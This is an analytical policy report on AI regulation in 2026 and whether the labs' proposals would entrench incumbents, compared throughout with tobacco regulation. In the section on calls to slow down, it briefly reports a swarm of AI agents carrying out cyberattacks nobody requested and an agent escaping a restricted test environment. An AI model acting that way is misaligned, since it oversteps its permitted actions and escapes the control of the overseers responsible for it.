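Smoking among adults fell by 0.3 percentage points a year from 2004 to 2012 and by 0.6 points a year from 2013 to 2019, after e-cigarettes became popular. Among people aged 18 to 24, the annual drop grew from 0.8 to 1.7 points. Levy and colleagues estimate that by 2018 adult smoking was 10% to 13% lower than it would have been without e-cigarettes. The estimate depends on their projection of smoking without e-cigarettes, and other changes in the same years could explain part of the difference.

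Levy and colleagues' evidence from share prices is weaker. Altria's shares fell from $56 in early 2017 to $34 in 2019, and British American Tobacco's from $53 to $25, while the US stock market rose over 30%. The paper links the fall to Juul's growth, but investors were also worried about the FDA's 2018 plan to cap nicotine in cigarettes. The paper also cites studies finding that smokers have become very sensitive to cigarette prices because they can switch to vaping. That is hard to reconcile with Altria's estimate that a 10% price rise cuts sales by only 3.5%.

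Levy and colleagues warned that premarket review would favour cigarette companies, which would have less reason to sell anything else if they had fewer independent rivals. They were right about which companies would get marketing orders, but did not foresee how many independents would keep selling without them. Altria and Reynolds therefore still face the competition that Levy and colleagues thought regulation might remove, and most of it now comes from companies whose products the FDA has never reviewed.

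## Which rules have AI labs asked for, and who opposes them?

Most leading AI labs now publicly ask for regulation, but they disagree about how strong it should be and who should enforce it, and some have changed their positions since 2023. None is in the position Philip Morris held in 2009, when it had half the market and backed a single bill that its main rivals opposed.

### From licences to a veto

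On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI models above a certain level of capability and have the power to revoke those licences. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry, warned that heavy rules could keep out small firms, and Senator Cory Booker worried that only a few companies would control the technology. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, published its own licensing proposal that month.

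Some smaller companies also welcomed governments' early interest in regulation. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, told Axios (2023) that he was glad of this interest, but he wanted different rules for companies like his than for those selling to consumers.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have made developers of the most expensive models adopt safety plans and face lawsuits over some catastrophic harms. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta objected that developers of open-weight models would be liable for what other people did with them. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", without quite endorsing it. Elon Musk, who owns the AI lab xAI, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom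 vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest models and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

So OpenAI had asked for licences and then fought a bill that did not require any. Its preference for federal rules could explain that, but in 2025 it asked for lighter federal rules as well. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules*, the company proposed giving labs that voluntarily shared information about their models with the government "liability protections including pre-emption from state-based regulations". That May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

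### What each lab wants now

On 17 June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set AI standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). A month later, Constantin's *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026) found that all three men had published plans that included independent testing, but differed over the role of the US government.

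The table shows the five largest developers' positions on the question that divides them most: what should happen before a powerful new model goes on sale. The rows for Microsoft and Meta rely on *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares the companies' policy statements.

| Company | Check before release | Could anyone stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
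| Anthropic | Developer's own tests, independent evaluators and government testing | Yes, the government |
| OpenAI | Evaluation by a federal testing centre | No, under its June 2026 blueprint |
| Google | Developer attests to an industry-funded body that it followed its safety framework | No general government power to block |
| Microsoft (2023) | Licence from a new regulator | Yes, by refusing the licence |
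| Meta | None, but the government sees partly trained models | No |

Among the AI labs, Anthropic has asked for the strongest government powers. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its June 2026 introduction to two policy papers, proposed letting the government block the release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Developers would also have to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator to review them publicly. The rules would cover only large companies that train models above a compute threshold. Anthropic also suggested that policymakers could start with lighter rules and tighten them as models improve.

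OpenAI published its plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), in the same month. It would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's testing centre for AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that CAISI could not block a release and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. An understaffed agency therefore could not hold up a product for years, as the FDA did, but it could also do little to stop a dangerous one.

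OpenAI answered the charge of entrenchment in its blueprint, writing that regulation should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Khan argued that the audits and evaluations would still act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up that reached the frontier. Whether they protected incumbents would depend on the threshold and on who paid for compliance, and OpenAI had specified neither. Khan also noted that OpenAI had defined safety narrowly. Its blueprint covered catastrophic risks but not privacy, discrimination or fraud, and rules on the last three impose continuing costs on any company with a mass-market product.

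Google would rather have the industry run most of the system. Its paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), a private body that companies would fund and a federal agency would supervise. FARO would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. Before releasing a materially new model, a lab would certify to FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework, and outside auditors would check its compliance once a year.

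Google also asked for several protections for audited companies. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, a company could fix problems before the auditors finished their report, and the report would go to FARO confidentially. Google's head of global affairs described the audits as "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). The white paper was less clear. It described FARO as a body that would enforce binding rules, but said only that labs "could" hire auditors while standards were still missing. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the plan would let Google help define which harms count as AI problems by reserving special oversight for frontier models and leaving ordinary products mostly to existing law.

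Incumbents would have more direct influence over FARO than over a government agency because their representatives would sit on its board, though the supervising agency's veto would limit that influence. Google wanted to replace the compute threshold with a test of what a model can do, which would spare a company that trained a large but harmless model.

Microsoft's 2023 blueprint went furthest in one respect, proposing that a new regulator license both the release of the most capable models and the data centres that train them. As one of the largest owners of such data centres, Microsoft would have had to bear the cost of the rule, but so would any smaller competitor that wanted to host training. Pielemeier and colleagues found no later plan from the company to replace this one, but they report that its president, Brad Smith, has criticised the current situation as "regulation without transparent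 or complete rules".

Meta opposes review of models before release. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in *The Future Is for Everyone* that delaying a model "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. He offered instead to give the government technical staff and access to models during training. His essay did not mention outside audits. Meta is large enough to afford compliance easily, so the ability to pay for rules does not by itself make a firm support them.

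### The state laws

Three states have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks: California with SB 53 in 2025, New York with the RAISE Act later that year and Illinois with SB 315 in 2026. Anthropic says on its *Policy* page that it advocated for all three. In August 2025, while the California legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies that complied with federal or European arrangements as complying with the state's rules. But by June 2026, OpenAI (2026) supported the three laws as the basis for a national standard. Google wrote that it had supported state legislation on safety frameworks and incident reporting, but did not name the bills.

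OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states first pass similar laws and Congress then adopts a national version that overrides state laws on the same risks. OpenAI has therefore kept asking for preemption since 2025, but its offer in return has grown from voluntary information sharing to mandatory evaluations, audits and incident reports. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, warned in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* against "policy creep" and a patchwork of state rules that would take up developers' time, "especially at start-ups and small companies". He also thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

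Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal, and only on the matters that law covered. This condition matters because, as Khan pointed out, Congress could preempt the state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop methods for some of the tests that are supposed to replace them. In the meantime, developers would face fewer obligations than they do now. That would benefit large and small developers alike, so it would not necessarily create a barrier to entry.

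The labs' agreement on state laws did not extend to a later proposal in the Massachusetts Senate, which would make big developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that the proposal put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI. The dispute follows from their earlier written positions. Anthropic wanted independent evaluators to review the substance of a lab's risk reports, whereas OpenAI and Google had proposed annual audits, which Google would at first have limited to whether a lab had followed its own procedures.

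### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went beyond rules about individual releases. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies had to slow the rate at which their models improve, for two reasons. AI was starting to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed three steps:

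- Labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, as some bank supervisors already get. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- The United States would seek an arrangement with China and other authoritarian governments.

Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, supported the general direction. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

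AI labs made a new round of appeals on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI improving itself, and control over the industry's overall pace. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, the government could block a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. This goes further than the June proposal, which dealt with deployment. Amodei also wanted decisions to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, so that they would not be secret or arbitrary.

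One of his suggestions was a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits voluntarily, but for only 14 days. A company that fears falling behind would want a longer delay only if its competitors had to wait too. So would a company that wanted to hold its competitors back, so the proposal is weak evidence of motive.

OpenAI made a different request the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and prove that their safeguards work before passing each limit. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where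 the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment.

Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". They also noted that the September appeals had led to no new laws or real enforcement.

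Congress may be more receptive from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. But Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination between labs are "legally challenging" and would need government support. US antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay better models could look like a violation, whatever its purpose. A July 2026 bill would exempt cooperation on safety from the antitrust laws.

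The effect of an exemption would depend on what counted as safety cooperation. Customers would lose little if labs could share only test results and reports of dangerous behaviour, but an exemption that also let them agree on release dates could allow the leading companies to avoid competing with one another. Cigarette companies may have coordinated their prices after the 1998 settlement, which is a reason for caution.

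A law that required every lab to wait 60 days would not need an antitrust exemption, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves. The labs could also legally lobby for such a law together. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when companies hope the law will hurt a competitor.

### The opponents

Much of the opposition to the AI labs comes from investors, smaller developers and critics outside the industry. These groups agree on little except that the leading labs should not write the rules.

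David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, applied the raising-rivals'-costs argument to AI when he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that the plan's requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", particularly when a lab sells one family of models, and that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

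Sacks's point about small custom models is weaker. Anthropic's June proposal would exempt them because it covers only large companies with models above the compute threshold, and Amodei's November principles also concern frontier developers. Sacks's argument about fixed costs applies better to a company just large enough to be covered. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones users can download and modify, so some supporters of regulation would want broader rules than the labs have proposed.

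Cohere has become more hostile to the labs' proposals since 2023. Pielemeier and colleagues list its post on who gets to define the rules for AI among competitors' responses to them. *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice* (Gomez, 2026), published on the day the heads of the three labs called for a coalition, described the alternatives in its headline as "sovereign AI or digital serfdom". The serf would be a country that relies on a few American labs. Cohere sells an alternative to those labs, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, as R.J. Reynolds did in 2004.

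The dispute over open-weight models is not simply between large and small firms. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it cannot recall them, so a government power to block or reverse a release is much harder to apply. Meta made a related argument against SB 1047, and in July 2026 Google, which sells closed models but also publishes open ones, joined a statement supporting open-weight models.

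Other critics accept that AI needs regulation but distrust the companies asking for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and winning the race it wanted to slow down. Slowing every lab by the same amount could preserve the leader's advantage, but a limit on the most capable models would stop the leader first and let other labs catch up. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but still objected to letting the industry police itself. Amodei agrees, and wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

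*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) attacks President Trump from the left for dismissing regulation, but opposes leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The critics in *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) worried more that rules would harm innovation and competition and help China. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

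### Election money

The labs' disagreements also show in their political donations. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in initial commitments. It wants a single national policy in place of state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own committees for state elections around the same time. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

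Donors announced these sums early on, and they are not totals for the November 2026 election. Brockman donated personally. The company he helps run supports the RAISE Act, but the committee he funds tried to end the career of the act's sponsor.

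## What would the proposed AI rules demand of a newcomer?

Under most of the AI rules that Congress considered in 2026, a start-up training its first model would have few or no obligations, and the largest labs would have the most. The proposals differ mainly in how they treat challengers, firms that spend about a billion dollars a year and might one day take customers from the leaders. A newer Senate bill would require companies to get permission before releasing a model, as the Tobacco Control Act does for new cigarettes, but the main House bill and Anthropic's proposals would not.

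### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its main duties applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte introduced a successor, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which replaced the single revenue threshold with three tiers.

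The lowest tier depends only on a compute threshold. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and a frontier developer is any company that has trained or started training one. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour, not counting salaries and failed experiments. Newer chips lower the cost, so a well-funded start-up could reach the threshold.

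| Tier | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; summarise the risks of internal use every three months; register and pay a fee | The same, plus $10,000 a day for not registering |
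| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months | $1 million per violation per day |

Developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below. Every frontier developer must write a short report giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, a way to contact the company, and the results of any risk assessments done under the developer's safety framework. A small developer does not need a framework, so it could probably write the report in a few days. But the maximum fine is the same for every developer, and a few days of fines at that level could close a start-up.

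A large developer's auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. The licensed evaluator of a very large developer has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about the evaluator's recommendations, and the evaluator then gives its opinion of the response. The evaluator cannot stop a release, but it must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

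The tiers start lower than they appear to because revenue and spending are counted over 36 months. Revenue of $50 million over that period is less than $17 million a year, and spending of $1 billion is about $333 million a year. The revenue test counts all the income of a company and its affiliates, so a new AI division of a supermarket chain would meet it immediately. But a company must meet both tests, so a lab that spent $3 billion of investors' money and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its models were.

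Some deadlines favour the companies already in the market. A company that is large when the bill becomes law has a year to publish its framework, hire an auditor and register, while one that becomes large later has 90 days. The Tobacco Control Act made a similar distinction when it let companies keep selling products they had launched by March 2011. But latecomers under that law had to wait years for a decision, whereas latecomers under the bill only have less time to complete the same steps.

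Slow FDA decisions under the tobacco law kept new products off the market, but a slow regulator would not hold up AI developers this way under the bill. A large developer must register before it develops or deploys a frontier model, but it only has to file a statement of ownership and contacts, which the government does not have to approve. Very large developers must also hire a licensed evaluator, and that duty starts only a year after the government first licenses one that has room for clients. If the Commerce Department takes three years to license anyone, these developers can operate without an evaluator in the meantime.

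### Thresholds, state laws and emergency orders

The regulator may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. It must review them at least every two years, taking into account inflation and improvements in chips and algorithms. As training gets cheaper, more start-ups will pass 10²⁶ operations, and the regulator could release them from the rules by raising the thresholds. But it would take an act of Congress to cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

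The July text would also keep states from filling the gap. It bars them from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The ban protects all AI developers, including those too small for the federal duties to apply. States would keep their powers over child safety, consumer protection, their own purchases of AI and laws that apply to businesses generally. The word "new" might save laws already in force, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, a commentary comparing the bill with a later draft by Anthropic, reads the bill as overriding existing laws in California, New York and Illinois.

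A newcomer would gain from one set of rules instead of several, but so would its larger rivals, which do business in more places. Trahan has since revised the bill. The version under consideration in early December no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The July text also gives the Secretary of Commerce power to suspend a frontier model, or restrict its development or use, if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving weapons, a cyberattack, certain crimes or a model escaping control. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, during which courts may review it only on constitutional grounds. The company can ask for a hearing, where the government must show adequate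 evidence for the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators can go to prison for up to ten years.

Models therefore stay on sale unless the government acts, as existing cigarettes did. The government's power to stop sales could still hurt a small firm more than a large one. During a 45-day order, a lab with ten models can sell the other nine, while a start-up with one model has no income and no judge to appeal to. But the definition of catastrophe is narrow, and the most capable models, which mostly belong to the leading labs, are the most likely to meet it.

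### State laws and Anthropic's framework

California's SB 53 uses the same compute threshold, 10²⁶ operations, and counts a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses both figures too. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note, the June draft's preemption clause could override both laws and Illinois's SB 315. In California, every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model, but only large ones must have a safety framework. California's revenue test looks at a single year, so a company needs roughly 30 times as much annual revenue to count as large there as under the FRONTIER Act.

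The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June sets its compute threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $14 million on the same assumptions. But it exempts small companies, covering a developer only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Either test is enough, so the framework would cover a lab that spends billions on research and development but sells nothing.

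A covered developer owes the full list at once:

- It tests its models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of research, and publishes a summary.
- It publishes a safety framework, certifies every year that it has followed it, and publishes a report on its overall risks every six months.
- It hires at least one independent evaluator, which publishes its own review of the risk report.
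- It runs a security programme against spies and thieves, tests its own defences and reports serious incidents within 15 days.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't require a licensed evaluator until a company averages about $1.7 billion a year in revenue and $3.3 billion in spending. Anthropic's proposal would require an independent evaluator at lower thresholds. This requirement could protect incumbents more than any other part of the proposal, since an evaluation takes up a larger share of a challenger's budget than of a leader's. Anthropic suggested government funding or a common industry fund for evaluators, mainly to keep them independent of the labs. A fund that charged companies by revenue would also spread the cost more evenly.

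In its paper, Anthropic left open whether an agency could block dangerous models itself or would have to sue. As safeguards against favouritism, Anthropic proposed that the agency hold equally capable models to the same standard and act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. A start-up would benefit from these safeguards as much as Anthropic would. The agency would also review the size tests every year, and Congress might later replace the compute threshold with one based on what models can do.

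### The leaked draft

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Bot Mutiny's account of the report, quotes the company as saying that the bill "represents the proposals" in its June framework. Critics soon pointed to differences between the bill and the framework.

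To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and noted that it did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

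The draft required independent evaluators but let them certify themselves, and labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft did not let the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have had to pass a new law to change either. According to Hashim, it would have overridden the three state laws and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim thought it handled security, models escaping containment and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act did.

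These weaknesses would not have kept newcomers out, because self-certified evaluators would be cheap and newcomers would have the same protection in court as incumbents. A weak rule can be bad for safety and still leave the market open, so the safety advocates' complaints are poor evidence of entrenchment.

David Sacks complained on competition grounds that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later put the 10²⁵ threshold at about a hundredth of the compute behind the leading models, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported. He is right that many more companies will pass 10²⁵ as chips improve. The June framework's size tests would still exempt start-ups, but his criticism would be justified if a bill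 kept the compute threshold and dropped those tests.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the framework into bill form for congressional offices that had wanted to see it that way. He said the company would rewrite the preemption language so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He argued that the power to block a model was substantial and that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" to it, though not one so high that the government could never use it. He also noted that the figures of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law.

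Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the government had to be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with AI are permanent. He also believed Anthropic had put its business interests first. His worry about delay is reasonable for an emergency, and a provisional order like the one in the FRONTIER Act would address it. Anthropic's worry about abuse also has some basis, since the government had already forced the company to withdraw a model in June.

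On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task by turning concepts into a complete document. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he called the preemption language too broad but said the company's position had not changed. By then he had published his own, tougher principles for a law, and Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*. The waiting period in those principles would burden a challenger less than a leader if it applied only to the most capable models.

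### Four firms under the same rules

Four hypothetical firms illustrate the differences. A start-up earns $10 million a year, spends $80 million and has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A challenger earns $200 million a year, spends $1.2 billion and has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶. The market leader earns $30 billion a year, spends $20 billion and trains with more than 10²⁷. A fourth firm earns $3 million a year by fine-tuning (further training) an open-weight model for hospitals, law firms and other clients. The original developer trained that model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the fine-tuning adds almost nothing to that.

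The last column of the table describes a hypothetical rule copied from the Tobacco Control Act. Models on sale at a cut-off date could stay on the market, and every new or altered model would need permission first.

| Firm | FRONTIER Act, July text | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's June framework | Tobacco-style rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Permission before its first sale |
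| Challenger | Framework, annual audit, registration, quarterly risk summaries, release and incident reports | Release and incident reports | All duties, including an independent evaluator | Permission for each new model |
| Leader | All duties, including a licensed evaluator | Framework, risk summaries, release and incident reports | All duties, including an independent evaluator | Permission for each new model, but old ones stay on sale |
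| Fine-tuner | Unclear: nothing, or release and incident reports | Unclear, for the same reason | Nothing | Permission for each client's version |

If the start-up raised money and trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, both the FRONTIER Act and the California law would require it to issue release and incident reports, while Anthropic's framework would still require nothing. The FRONTIER Act would classify it as large if it spent $1 billion within three years and had $50 million in revenue.

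The challenger spends $100 million a month, so it would reach that point after ten months and have to comply three months later. At this rate it would never count as very large, because it would spend only $3.6 billion in three years. It would have every duty on Anthropic's list, because it spends more than $1 billion a year. California would still treat it as small, because the state looks only at revenue.

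If the full list cost every company $20 million a year, a figure chosen for illustration, it would take 1.7% of the challenger's spending and 0.1% of the leader's. That burden is 17 times heavier for the challenger, as the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts, but it's hard to believe that 1.7% would decide whether a company of this size stayed in the market. The cost could matter more if a shortage of qualified evaluators raised the price of evaluations. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether that had happened.

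Under the tobacco-style rule, the challenger's main cost would be what it spent while waiting for approval. If the regulator decided within 180 days, the time the Tobacco Control Act allows, the company would spend about $600 million more before it could sell its new model. At the FDA's actual average of 507 days, it would spend about $1.7 billion. Some of that would go towards its next model, but the company would have no income from the one under review. The leader would have to wait for approval of its new models too, but it would keep selling its old ones to existing customers.

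Whether the rules cover the fine-tuner depends on how the compute threshold is worded. The FRONTIER Act counts "the original training run" together with any later fine-tuning, and California's law has almost the same words. The hospital version of the model therefore totals more than 10²⁶ operations. If fine-tuning counts as having "trained" that model, this tiny company is a frontier developer and faces the same maximum fines as any other. If the company is responsible only for the compute it used itself, it has no frontier developer obligations. The bill does not specify which reading is right.

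Anthropic's size tests avoid the problem that a tobacco-style rule would create for this firm. Such a rule would put it out of business, because each client's version would count as a new product. At the FDA's 2016 estimate of just under $500,000 per device application, filing for 30 versions would cost about $15 million, five times the firm's yearly revenue.

An emergency order against the company that developed the original model could also hurt the fine-tuner. Such an order covers altered versions of the model and even later models trained largely on its output. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. An independent firm that downloaded the model a year earlier may not be bound, even though the order covers its version.

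Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the current bill closest to the tobacco-style rule. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that would require developers of advanced models to get approval before each release. It would cover only advanced models, so the start-up and the fine-tuner would be exempt if the bill defined those models well. Another bill, the SAFE AI Act, is a bipartisan discussion draft in the House. Its sponsors had announced an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, both bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

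### Permission without a law

While Congress debated these bills, the administration began controlling releases without legislation. On 28 May 2026 it withdrew an executive order on reviewing AI models hours before President Trump was due to sign it, after calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to the news site TensorFeed. He signed a weaker version on 2 June. It invited developers to submit their most advanced models voluntarily for up to 30 days of federal review before release, down from 90 days in the earlier version. The House draft came out two days later, and the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

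The voluntary system lasted ten days before the government used compulsion. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, which normally restrict sales to foreigners, to Anthropic's two most advanced models. According to LawAI, this was in practice an order to end all public access to one of them, Fable. The models returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a Lawfare article, reports that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

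According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), by August the administration was "regularly preventing" releases of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. In November The Information reported that officials were refusing to release information about the system. The White House's SI Force, which deals with what the administration calls super intelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Such audits are a central duty in the FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed.

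The July text of that bill would have limited this practice. Any official, including the president, would have needed an emergency order to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could still have restricted a model for other stated reasons, such as a security flaw that foreign spies might exploit, so the clause might not have prevented what happened in June.

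The two companies known to have changed a release under this system, Anthropic and OpenAI, make the strongest public models. An unwritten rule for the most capable models binds the leaders first, whereas the tobacco law's 2007 cut-off date spared Marlboro. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best models, which gave its competitors an opening. But a challenger that catches up has no published threshold to plan around, no deadline by which the government must answer, and no way to find out beforehand whether the rule will apply to its next model.

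## How far does the tobacco comparison carry over to AI?

Leading AI companies' support for a rule is some evidence that the rule would protect them, but weaker evidence than many of their critics suppose when they cite tobacco as proof. Cigarettes and AI models also differ in ways that affect how easily a rule could entrench any company and how much that would harm the public.

### What a firm's support shows

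A company may back a rule because it expects the rule to hurt its competitors more than itself. It may fear a harsher rule later, as Philip Morris executives did when they chose to act under a Republican Congress. It may want to look responsible, or its managers may believe the product is dangerous and that no company can afford to deal with the danger alone. Only the first of these motives depends on the rule entrenching anyone, and a company can have all of them at once.

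For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts and heard several of these explanations. A policy analyst thought some companies sincerely put public safety first. A philanthropic funder said a large company might back regulation when its competitors were doing something unpopular, for example with consumers' private data. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want the law to require what they already did, so that only their competitors would have to spend more.

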